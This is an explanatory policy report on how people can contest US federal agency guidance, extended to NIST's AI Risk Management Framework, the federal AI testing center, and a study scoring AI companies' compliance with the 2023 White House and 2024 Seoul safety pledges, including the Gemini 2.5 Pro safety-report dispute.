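The bulletin applies only to "significant" guidance. A document is significant if, for example, it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, materially harm public health or safety, or raise novel legal or policy issues. Each agency must list such documents online and accept electronic requests to issue, reconsider, modify or rescind them. It must also name an office to take complaints about staff who ignore the bulletin or treat significant guidance as binding.

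Under the bulletin, agencies need not formally respond to comments on most of this guidance. The main exception is "economically significant" guidance, mostly guidance above the $100 million threshold, for which an agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments and post a document responding to them. Three months later, OMB issued slightly firmer instructions on complaints. Its memorandum, *Implementation of Executive Order 13422* (Portman, 2007), told agencies to make sure that complaint offices respond "promptly and appropriately", but set no deadline.

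These limits leave out most guidance. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) cites a 2018 House committee report that found at least 13,000 guidance documents issued since 2008, at least 536 of them significant. If those figures are roughly representative, the bulletin covers about one document in 25, and its duty to respond to comments covers even fewer. The bulletin also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

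### The Administrative Conference's advice

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which commissioned Parrillo's interviews, gives the most detailed account of what a fair challenge would involve. In Recommendation 2017-5, on policy statements, it advises agencies to give people a "fair opportunity" to argue for another lawful approach, or for changing or withdrawing the statement. It also advises them to name in each statement the officials who take such requests.

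Several of the Conference's suggestions address problems that Parrillo found. Like him, it wants agencies to publish their reasons when they accept an alternative that others might use. It also suggests that they consider giving requests to an office used to working with outsiders. If frontline officials refuse an exception they could have made, an appeal should go to someone senior who is not their direct superior, which would avoid the main weakness of FDA's procedure. Agencies could also let ombudsmen or associations bring proposals, which might spare a company from confronting its own reviewer.

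The 2017 recommendation left out interpretive rules, partly because the research had concentrated on policy statements. Ronald Levin, a senior fellow of the Conference, thought the same principles should apply to them. He argued that treating an interpretive rule as binding because the underlying statute is binding assumes that the agency has read the statute correctly, which is what a challenger disputes.

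The Conference largely adopted this position two years later. Recommendation 2019-1 calls for a fair opportunity to seek modification, rescission or waiver of an interpretive rule, and warns that an internal appeal may not be a fair opportunity if pursuing it costs too much. It also lets agencies respond briefly to requests that are repetitive, frivolous or made in bad faith. To make guidance easier to find, Recommendation 2019-3 calls on agencies to put it online, keep it current and label documents they have withdrawn.

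The recommendations of the Administrative Conference of the United States are not binding. The Conference leaves implementation to the agencies, and many of its suggestions apply only as far as resources allow.

### The 2019 executive order

President Trump tried a stronger approach in October 2019 with Executive Order 13891, *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents* (Federal Register, 2019). Each agency had to put all its guidance in a single searchable online database, often called a guidance portal, and any document missing from it could not remain in effect. Unlike the 2007 bulletin, the order gave agencies a reason to publish their guidance, but it relied on them to apply it.

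Agencies also had to write regulations letting the public petition them to withdraw or modify guidance, and to name the officials who would receive petitions. For significant guidance, the order generally required at least 30 days of public comment, a public response to major concerns, approval by the agency's head or another presidential appointee, and White House review.

The order was less strict about petitions. It set no deadline for deciding them and did not require agencies to explain refusals, so any such duty had to come from an agency's own regulations or the APA. Like the bulletin, it created no right enforceable in court. It also exempted guidance on military and foreign affairs, unless the guidance concerned procurement or trade in non-defence goods and services.

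Crews, of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, counts 32 departments and agencies that adopted regulations under the order. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021, and 22 of the 32 have since revoked their regulations. Some had barely taken effect. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Guidance Document Procedures Rescission* (2021), for example, ended a rule the council had issued three months earlier.

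FDA kept its rule even though its parent department revoked a department-wide guidance regulation in 2022. The most likely explanation is that Congress had required FDA to have such a rule, while the other agencies were following an executive order that the next president could cancel.

The procedures differ most in what an agency has to do once it receives a challenge:

| Procedure | Who can start | Must the agency answer? | Deadline | If it does not answer |
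|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA petition, section 553(e) | Any interested person | Yes, with brief reasons for a refusal | None fixed | Petitioner can sue over unreasonable delay |
| FDA rule | Any affected party outside FDA | No | None | Supervisors and ombudsmen can hear complaints of misuse |
| 2007 bulletin | Any member of the public | Only to comments on economically significant drafts | None fixed | No remedy in court |
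| Conference recommendations | Any member of the public | Advice to give a fair hearing | None | No remedy |
| Executive Order 13891, until 2021 | Any member of the public | To major concerns in comments on significant guidance | None for petitions | No remedy in court |

### What governs guidance in 2025 and 2026

Trump's return to office in 2025 does not seem to have fully restored the 2019 system. In April 2026, Crews still described the databases as remnants and listed the 22 revocations as still in effect. He listed none for ten agencies, including the Department of Defense and the Department of Commerce, which contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

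FDA's rule remains in force. A copy of *Good guidance practices* checked in August 2026 lists no amendment since 2018, and in June 2026 another FDA regulation, *Guidance documents*, still referred to guidance issued under the rule. The 2007 bulletin also appears to be in effect. The Conference treated it as current in 2019, and the Department of Transportation's undated *Background on Guidance* page lists it among the documents on how agencies use guidance. The right to petition under the APA is unchanged.

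The Justice Department's policy on guidance has changed with the party in power. In November 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions barred the department from using guidance to impose new obligations on the public. Merrick Garland withdrew that policy in July 2021, and Pam Bondi reinstated it in February 2025. The policy instructs the department's own staff. It may stop some improper guidance, but it gives outsiders no way to demand an answer.

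Members of Congress have tried to write the databases into law. The Guidance Out of Darkness Act, introduced in 2018 and again in 2019, would have required agencies to publish guidance on their own websites and on one central site. Neither bill had passed when the Conference wrote about them in August 2019. Crews had to compile his 2025 count from leftover databases, which suggests that no such law was working by then either. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Good Guidance Practices* (2024) argues for reviving the reforms.

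Under the administration's "10-to-1" policy, agencies are supposed to rescind at least ten existing regulatory actions for each new regulation they propose. A law firm's review, *2025 FDA in Focus and 2026 Outlook*, questions how the policy fits with the APA and with FDA's guidance rule. The FDA rule sets out steps for taking comment on new guidance but none for withdrawing a document outright. A patients' group that relies on strict guidance could therefore lose it without notice and would have to petition afterward.

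### How much people use these procedures

There is decent evidence on how much guidance exists but very little on how often anyone succeeds in changing it. Crews found 70,410 guidance documents in 2025, a count he calls conservative, down from 108,000 in 2024. Because he works from what is left of the databases, the drop could mean that agencies withdrew documents or that they stopped maintaining the lists.

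FDA's search page links to more than 2,700 draft and final guidance documents. The agency's 2024 report omits how many people asked it to revise or withdraw one, how long it took to decide, and how often it agreed. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the suggestion process changes guidance. Publishing them would take much less work than answering every comment, and would probably show more about the rule's value than anything now in the report.

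The few comment totals available are small. OMB received 31 comments on its draft bulletin, and FDA received just over 30 sets of comments on its draft report. Both documents were about procedure, which interests few people outside law and industry, so a disputed drug policy might draw far more. Still, the totals suggest that an agency can invite comments without receiving more than it can read.

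### Whether procedure makes agencies slow or silent

Agencies issue guidance largely because it is quick. Critics of these reforms expect agencies to take longer to publish it if they have to accept and answer comments. Some agencies might publish nothing and settle each question privately with the company concerned, the outcome Parrillo warned about.

The Administrative Conference of the United States recommended against a government-wide duty to invite written comments on guidance, except for the most extraordinary documents. It thought that an understaffed agency might collect comments, never process them, and leave its guidance in draft indefinitely, so that people would not know whether to follow it. It suggested that agencies either make clear which drafts reflect their current thinking or set a date on which a draft will automatically take effect or lapse.

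FDA's record is the best available test, and it only partly supports the critics. With its rule in place, the agency announced an average of 101 guidance documents a year from 2005 to 2010 and 173 a year from 2011 to 2019. In fiscal year 2023, it issued more than 190. An agency can evidently take comment on its important guidance and still publish many guidance documents.

But the figures don't show that the rule has no drawbacks. It applied throughout, so it cannot explain the increase, and nobody knows how much FDA would have published without it. The totals also seem to count a draft and its final version separately, since each gets its own notice, so they are a poor measure of how long drafts wait. Commenters in 2024 asked FDA to finalise drafts sooner. FDA says that being able to skip advance comment helped it issue guidance quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. A smaller agency might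 have more trouble with the rule.

Reformers anticipated that agencies might avoid the procedures by using less formal channels. FDA may not use a speech, press release or similar channel to announce new expectations to a broad audience for the first time. OMB's bulletin has a similar rule. Both exempt letters to individual companies, though the bulletin covers those likely to set a precedent and have a substantial impact. The government's letters about pulsing brake lights would probably fall outside the bulletin, because they applied the law to particular products. So the concern about private decisions is partly justified, even under a well-designed rule.

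The amount of work also depends on which procedure an agency adopts. Naming an official to receive requests takes little effort, while explaining the rejection of every comment on every document takes a great deal. The 2019 order's approval requirement takes up the time of an agency's top officials, who have the least to spare. The objection that these procedures cause delay is therefore much stronger against a duty to answer all comments than against a duty to answer a serious, reasoned request to withdraw one document. None of the reforms imposed the narrower duty across the government with a fixed deadline.

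The Conference also worried that if agencies routinely took comments on guidance, they might come to see it as legitimate enough to replace regulations altogether. A company might then be able to comment on each policy but lose the stronger protections that come with a regulation. FDA already issues far more guidance than regulations.

### Reviewing the reasons for guidance instead

Law professor Mark Seidenfeld proposed in 2011 that courts stop reviewing the procedure behind guidance and review its substance instead. A judge would ask whether the agency had adequate reasons for a document, rather than whether the document is really a regulation.

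This would still let the agency issue guidance quickly, without having to guess whether a court would later call it a regulation. A challenger could get a ruling on whether the policy makes sense, whereas at present a company that wins on procedure may see the agency take comments and then adopt the same policy. The family near the chemical plant might benefit too, because a judge could examine why the agency gave small leaks a low priority, even if the document was flexible enough to survive a procedural challenge.

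The proposal would not solve the problem of delay, however. Judges can review reasons only if the agency has recorded them, so a cautious agency would probably write a long defence of each important document before issuing it. Courts would also have to hear challenges to guidance that many now consider too tentative to review under *Bennett*, which would mean more lawsuits. An agency worried about those lawsuits might give less guidance, as it might under a heavy comment requirement.

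Seidenfeld's approach also depends on someone being able to afford to sue. It would help everyone else mainly through the written reasons. A patients' group that knew why FDA had adopted a policy could petition against the weakest part of the explanation, and FDA would find it harder to defend a vague reply.

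## Federal AI guidance and the NIST risk framework

Most procedures for contesting guidance are designed for agencies that have some power over the people who read it. NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards, has almost no power over AI developers. Yet its AI Risk Management Framework is probably the closest thing the United States has to a general federal standard for handling AI risk, and other bodies can make parts of it binding.

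### How NIST wrote the framework

Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size, in any industry, that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Part 1 lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness. Part 2 divides risk management into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI risk ("govern"), works out what could go wrong in a particular setting ("map"), tests for it ("measure") and decides what to do about the results ("manage").

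The framework does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop. A developer could carry out all four functions carefully and still release a model that others consider dangerous. A critic can therefore show more easily that a company skipped a step than that it made a bad decision.

NIST consulted more than the APA would have required for a regulation. It issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST accepted comments on the second draft until late September 2022 and planned a two-day online workshop for October. NIST released the final framework on January 26, 2023. Its main web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still directs readers to the comments the agency received, so an outsider can compare what a company or advocacy group asked for with the final text.

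Having NIST, which is not a regulator, write the framework had some advantages. No federal regulator covers AI in every industry, and a company has less reason to hide its problems from an agency that cannot punish it. But NIST can do nothing about a company that claims to follow the framework and doesn't.

### How the framework gains force elsewhere

State legislatures have given the framework its clearest legal role. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. As enacted in 2025, it protects a defendant that both discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (a 2024 supplement to the main framework) or another recognised framework.

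Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. As passed, it offered a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, a similar international standard or an equivalent. Colorado postponed the act's start date from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge the act. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the US Justice Department intervened in that suit, and that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. Companies therefore cannot assume that the defence in the 2024 text still applies.

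Both acts referred to the latest version of NIST's framework, so NIST can change the terms of a state defence without a vote in the state legislature. It has no such influence under federal law. Both acts also left enforcement to the state attorney general. Someone who lost a job because of a biased system could complain to that office, but could not sue under either act to argue that the company had misapplied the framework.

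Buyers and insurers can also press companies to follow voluntary frameworks. CPO Magazine quotes a commentator who says that voluntary frameworks such as NIST's cybersecurity guidance "gain teeth" when procurement offices, auditors, insurers and customers start expecting them. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs when they judge whether a company took enough care. Both are informed predictions about AI guidance, and neither source shows that it is already being used this way.

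A private contract can make the framework binding. If a hospital's contract requires its AI supplier to follow the framework, the hospital can demand evidence of compliance and sue over a breach. Patients usually cannot, and the hospital may prefer a discount to a public dispute. The framework's general language also makes a breach hard to prove unless the contract specifies tests or records.

### The revision ordered in 2025

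In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the White House also called for new federal procurement standards requiring AI sold to the government to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

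In August 2026, more than a year later, version 1.0 was still the current text, and NIST described a revision as "in progress". By early December, NIST does not appear to have published a draft or invited comments on the revision. It has continued to build on the existing framework, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a new profile on critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

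The lack of visible consultation is odd because NIST consulted widely on other AI documents over the same period. NIST says it took public input on templates for documenting AI systems until September 16. It also took input until October 6 on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), its draft on testing methods. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting, held in response to the Action Plan, that brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. Evidently, NIST can still ask the public for advice when it is acting on a White House instruction.

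NIST may yet publish a draft, and it has less to consult about when it has been ordered to delete certain references. But comments could still be useful. For example, a company that uses the framework to test a medical chatbot might want to know whether deleting "misinformation" means it can stop checking for false health advice, or only that it should use another name for the problem.

Someone who objects to the revision has few options. NIST does not have to take comments on a nonbinding document. Anyone could write to the agency or petition it under the APA, but NIST might reply that the framework is not a "rule" even in the APA's broad sense, because it does not implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. Congress could hold a hearing or amend the 2020 act, which is probably the more realistic way to force an explanation.

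Anyone suing over the revision would have to show that it has legal consequences. The best argument rests on the state defences, since a change in NIST's text could change what a company must prove in a Texas court. A federal judge would probably answer that the Texas legislature created that consequence by referring to NIST. A company would also struggle to show harm while it can rely on another recognised framework. People the Colorado act was meant to protect might have a stronger grievance if the revision made the defence easier to claim, but they would have to show that the new wording was likely to injure them.

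### The center that tests frontier models

NIST also houses the federal government's main office for testing advanced AI. The Biden administration set it up as a counterpart to Britain's AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dickey's *AI by any other name* notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

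The center tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, were announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on May 5, 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that the center had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the administration's priorities. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed to let testers see what the underlying model can do.

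This gives the government information that no outside critic has, but the center has no veto. NIST describes the aim as voluntary product improvements. If the center found a serious danger and the developer disagreed, it would have to persuade the company or alert another part of government.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and that in August Congress began asking why. The center had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

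The center and its partners do still publish methods:

- In October, NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the document is aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.
- Later that month, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with the center.
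- On November 24, the center released a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much an AI system increases what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments through February 22.

An outsider can therefore tell the center how to measure a danger but can't learn what the center found when it measured one. Other researchers can use the published methods on released models, but the methods don't help anyone judge an unreleased model or check whether a developer acted on a warning.

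The center may also be growing closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

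The move could weaken legal accountability too. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the APA, and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover White House staff whose only function is to advise the president. If decisions about testing moved to the White House along with the officials, outsiders would have even less to review or request.

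Outsiders may see little of a separate testing framework. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a classified process to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), thought the arrangement might build on the center's existing evaluations.

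The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalised this framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The document was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some cyber tests may need to stay secret because their details could help an attacker. That concern applies much less to the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens when the government and a developer disagree.

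### Following a testing guideline into a contract

Suppose the center publishes a guideline on testing models for dangerous hacking skills, the leading developers adopt it, and a federal department then refuses to buy any model whose maker has not followed it. NIST has already drafted a similar guideline, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on running automated tests on language models. NIST sought comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, and hoped developers would adopt the practices voluntarily.

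Anyone can comment on the guideline while it is a draft, including a security researcher who thinks the tests are too easy, but the center does not have to respond. A court would not intervene, because the center has not made a final decision.

Publishing the final version probably meets the first condition for final agency action, that the agency has completed its decision. The second condition, that the action has legal consequences, is harder to meet because a developer that ignores the guideline loses no right and risks no penalty. The D.C. Circuit held in the coal-mining case that pressure to conform is not enough. The researcher and the developer can both ask the center to change the document, but neither is likely to get a court to review it.

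Developers that adopt the guideline act as private companies, so the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply. A rival that thinks the guideline is badly designed has no one to sue. However, a developer that advertises compliance and then skips the tests may face an enforcement suit for deception.

A developer that wants to sell to the department can formally challenge the contract condition by filing a bid protest with the Court of Federal Claims or the Government Accountability Office, an arm of Congress. It generally has to file before bids are due. It does not have to satisfy *Bennett v. Spear*, because procurement law provides its own route to review.

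Federal procurement law allows restrictive conditions only as far as an agency needs them or another law authorises them. The developer could argue that the department is buying software to summarise documents and does not need a hacking test. It could also challenge the guideline itself, for example by showing that the test gives the same model different scores on different days. But reviewers usually defer to agencies on what they need, and a department could plausibly want assurance about any model it connects to its network. If the developer won, the department would have to reconsider the condition for that purchase, but the guideline would remain in place.

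The department might instead write the condition into a regulation for all its purchases. The APA exempts rules about contracts from notice and comment, but a separate procurement statute generally requires public comment on rules that impose significant costs on contractors. The security researcher would then get a second chance to object.

The outcome is hardest to predict if the department bars any model that scores below a certain level on the center's test. The developer could then argue that the center's score is itself final agency action. As in *Bennett*, one agency would issue an opinion that another could not safely ignore. The score would also apply a general standard to a particular product, as the government's letters about pulsing brake lights did. The center would reply that the department made the decision. The developer's argument seems fairly strong if the department has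 no power to disregard the score, and weak if the score is only one factor among several.

The researcher cannot use any of these contract remedies, because only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can file a bid protest. An employee of the developer might be able to sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, and keep a share of any money recovered, if the company knowingly lied to the department about its test results and the lie mattered to the department's decision to pay. Such a suit would punish the company for lying about the results, but it would not help the researcher, whose complaint is that the test is too easy to pass.

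## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges, and how outsiders scored them

A company can adopt NIST's framework without promising anything to anyone. In 2023 and 2024, most of the leading AI developers went further and made public promises to governments. Some of these promises were concrete enough that outsiders have tried to check whether the companies kept them.

### What the companies promised

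Seven companies made the first set of promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming.
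2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people tell whether AI made a picture or recording, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests.
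7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises last until regulations covering much the same issues take effect. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any already released. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out this limit within days. Read literally, the promises would never require a company slightly behind the leaders to publish a report. The companies that joined in September 2023 accepted a broader version, which covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

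The second set of promises came in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea. Sixteen companies signed, nine of which had also signed the White House commitments. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk back below a threshold.

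The Seoul signatories also promised to report publicly on how they carried out these commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help assess their models.

### Which promises outsiders can check

The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 was the easiest to check because it had a date and a visible result. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of it. Outsiders can also see whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws or has published a report on a new model. But neither set of pledges gives a deadline for model reports, which mattered in 2025.

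The promises on red-teaming and weight security are reasonably clear, but outsiders can't directly observe whether companies keep them. For example, the public can't tell whether a company has a programme to catch employees stealing weights unless the company discloses it.

Other promises are too vague for anyone to check. The White House text commits companies to "protecting children" and "advancing privacy" without defining how much is enough, so even an inspector with full access to a company could not tell whether it had complied. The Seoul promise to halt a dangerous model is much more specific, but it depends on thresholds that the company sets. The text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it assigns nobody outside the company to do this.

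### How the 2025 study worked

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to check the White House promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. For instance, they split the promise to reward outside reporting into two questions and the promise to publish reports into seven.

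A company earned a point on a question if its own public documents showed it had done what the question described, and no point otherwise. The researchers accepted only material the companies had deliberately published by the end of 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. They excluded leaks, news stories and outside analysis so that each company controlled the evidence used to score it. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

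Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs, recording a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so that rate is respectable, but the scoring still depended a good deal on judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

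The average score was 53%, and no company earned every point:

| Joined | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Membership itself could earn two of the 30 points, because the researchers counted the forum as a way of sharing information about risks, but this explains at most about 7 percentage points of the 33-point gap. Apple's low score may partly reflect its late start, since it had only five months to publish anything before the cutoff.

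### One score worked by hand

Google's result shows how the researchers turned documents into a number. On red-teaming, Google earned one point for describing its internal tests and another for working with outside testers. It missed the third because its technical report on Gemini did not cover every danger the White House had listed, leaving out what happens when a model uses tools or interacts with other systems. That made two points out of three. The other commitments worked the same way:

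| Commitment | Google's points | Google's score | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 75% | 53% |
| Model weight security | 1 of 3 | 33% | 23% |
| Rewards for outside reporting | 1 of 2 | 50% | 34% |
| Watermarks and similar tools | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | 86% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 of 4 | 100% | 55% |
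| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| Total | 23 of 30 | 77% | 53% |

Every question counts equally, so public reporting has more than three times the weight of rewards for outside reporting. If each commitment counted equally instead, Google would score 72% and fall behind Microsoft, at 74%.

Some of the scores are also debatable. The White House text lets a company either set up a reward programme for reporting AI flaws or add AI to an existing one. Google did the second, which seems to satisfy the commitment, but it got only half marks because the researchers scored the two options separately. If either option earned full marks, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

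On weight security, by contrast, the researchers may have been generous to Google. They gave it its single point for a general statement that access is limited to staff with a business need. Cohere got nothing for a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure because it didn't specifically mention weights. These choices would change a company's score by a few percentage points, so the gap between OpenAI and Apple is meaningful, much more so than the order of the top four.

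### The weakest area and the recommendations

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this promise as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from how they score Palantir, which does not appear to develop frontier models. The average is 17% if Palantir is counted as failing and 23% if it gets full marks because the promise does not apply. Giving it full marks also raises Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47%.

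The 92% for watermarks has a similar weakness. Half the companies got full marks automatically because they did not make models that produce images or sound. The other half averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from the exercise. Governments should write commitments precisely enough to show what would count as meeting them. They should fit commitments to each company's business, so that companies without a frontier model are not promising to protect one. They should also build in public checks, for example by having companies report after six months on what they did about each promise. The researchers cite Anthropic's page matching its actions to its commitments as a model for others.

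The third recommendation seems the most useful, because a company that has to report on each promise will quickly learn which ones are too vague to report on. It would also have been easy to include in 2023, when the companies were already negotiating with the White House.

### What a low score means

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but a company can keep a promise without publishing any. For example, a developer might have a large team watching for employees who copy model weights, but not discuss it because the details could help a thief. It would score zero on insider threats, the same as a developer with no such team.

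IBM may well have guarded against insider threats when training its Granite models without getting credit for it. It sells clients services for detecting such threats, but it earned no points on weight security because it had not clearly said that it used these protections when training its own models.

Scores can also be too high. A company that publishes a convincing description of a security programme gets the point even if the programme doesn't work, because nobody inspects it. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child safety groups, although they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

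The researchers acknowledge that the companies never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. They argue that it is still fair to judge companies on what they disclose because the companies made their promises so publicly. That is reasonable if the aim is to show how little the public can verify, but it does not justify reading 53% as the share of promises companies kept.

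The scores come closest to measuring compliance on public reporting, because companies had promised to publish. Even so, the researchers scored each company's flagship model without first establishing that it was powerful enough for the promise to apply. The scores also reflect a single point in time. Google earned six of seven points for public reporting on evidence up to December 2024, and three months later it released a more powerful model without a safety report.

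### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it beat rivals on standard tests by "meaningful margins", which made it hard to argue that the model was too weak for the pledges to cover. Within days Google offered it to all free Gemini users without publishing a model card, the document in which it normally describes a model's safety tests.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported on April 9 that critics saw the missing report as a breach of the White House and Seoul pledges, and of a similar code that the G7 countries had drawn up in October 2023. Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. According to TIME, a Google executive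 had said there was no report because the release was "experimental".

Google then published the documents in stages. On April 16, 22 days after the release, it published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Fortune quoted an expert who called the card's safety information "meager" and a Google spokesperson who said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that the company had gone back on its commitments. On April 28 Google added 17 pages on specific tests, which found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The added pages mentioned outside testers without naming them. Google published a longer report in late June.

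Sixty members of the UK Parliament from several parties accused Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI on August 29. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and say when they did their tests.

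Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute was among its testers. It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were testers. But it said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and had explicitly violated its promise to explain how governments were involved. The second charge is stronger, because reporters asked for that explanation in April and Google didn't give it until August.

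The late model card is harder to call a breach, because the pledges set no deadline for reports. Google's excuse that the model was experimental was still weak, since hundreds of millions of people could use it. The UK institute's late access did not clearly break the Seoul pledge either, because companies had agreed only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", not to give a government the model before release. But tests that begin after a release cannot affect the decision to release.

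The letter led Google to name testers that it had not named in any of its reports and to disclose when the institute got access. In its replies to reporters, Google did not accept any of the three requests, and it faced no penalty. It took sixty legislators and a press campaign to get one question answered, and few complaints will attract that much support.

PauseAI told TIME that it had concentrated on Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. Other companies had similar gaps. OpenAI published its safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and by late August xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July.

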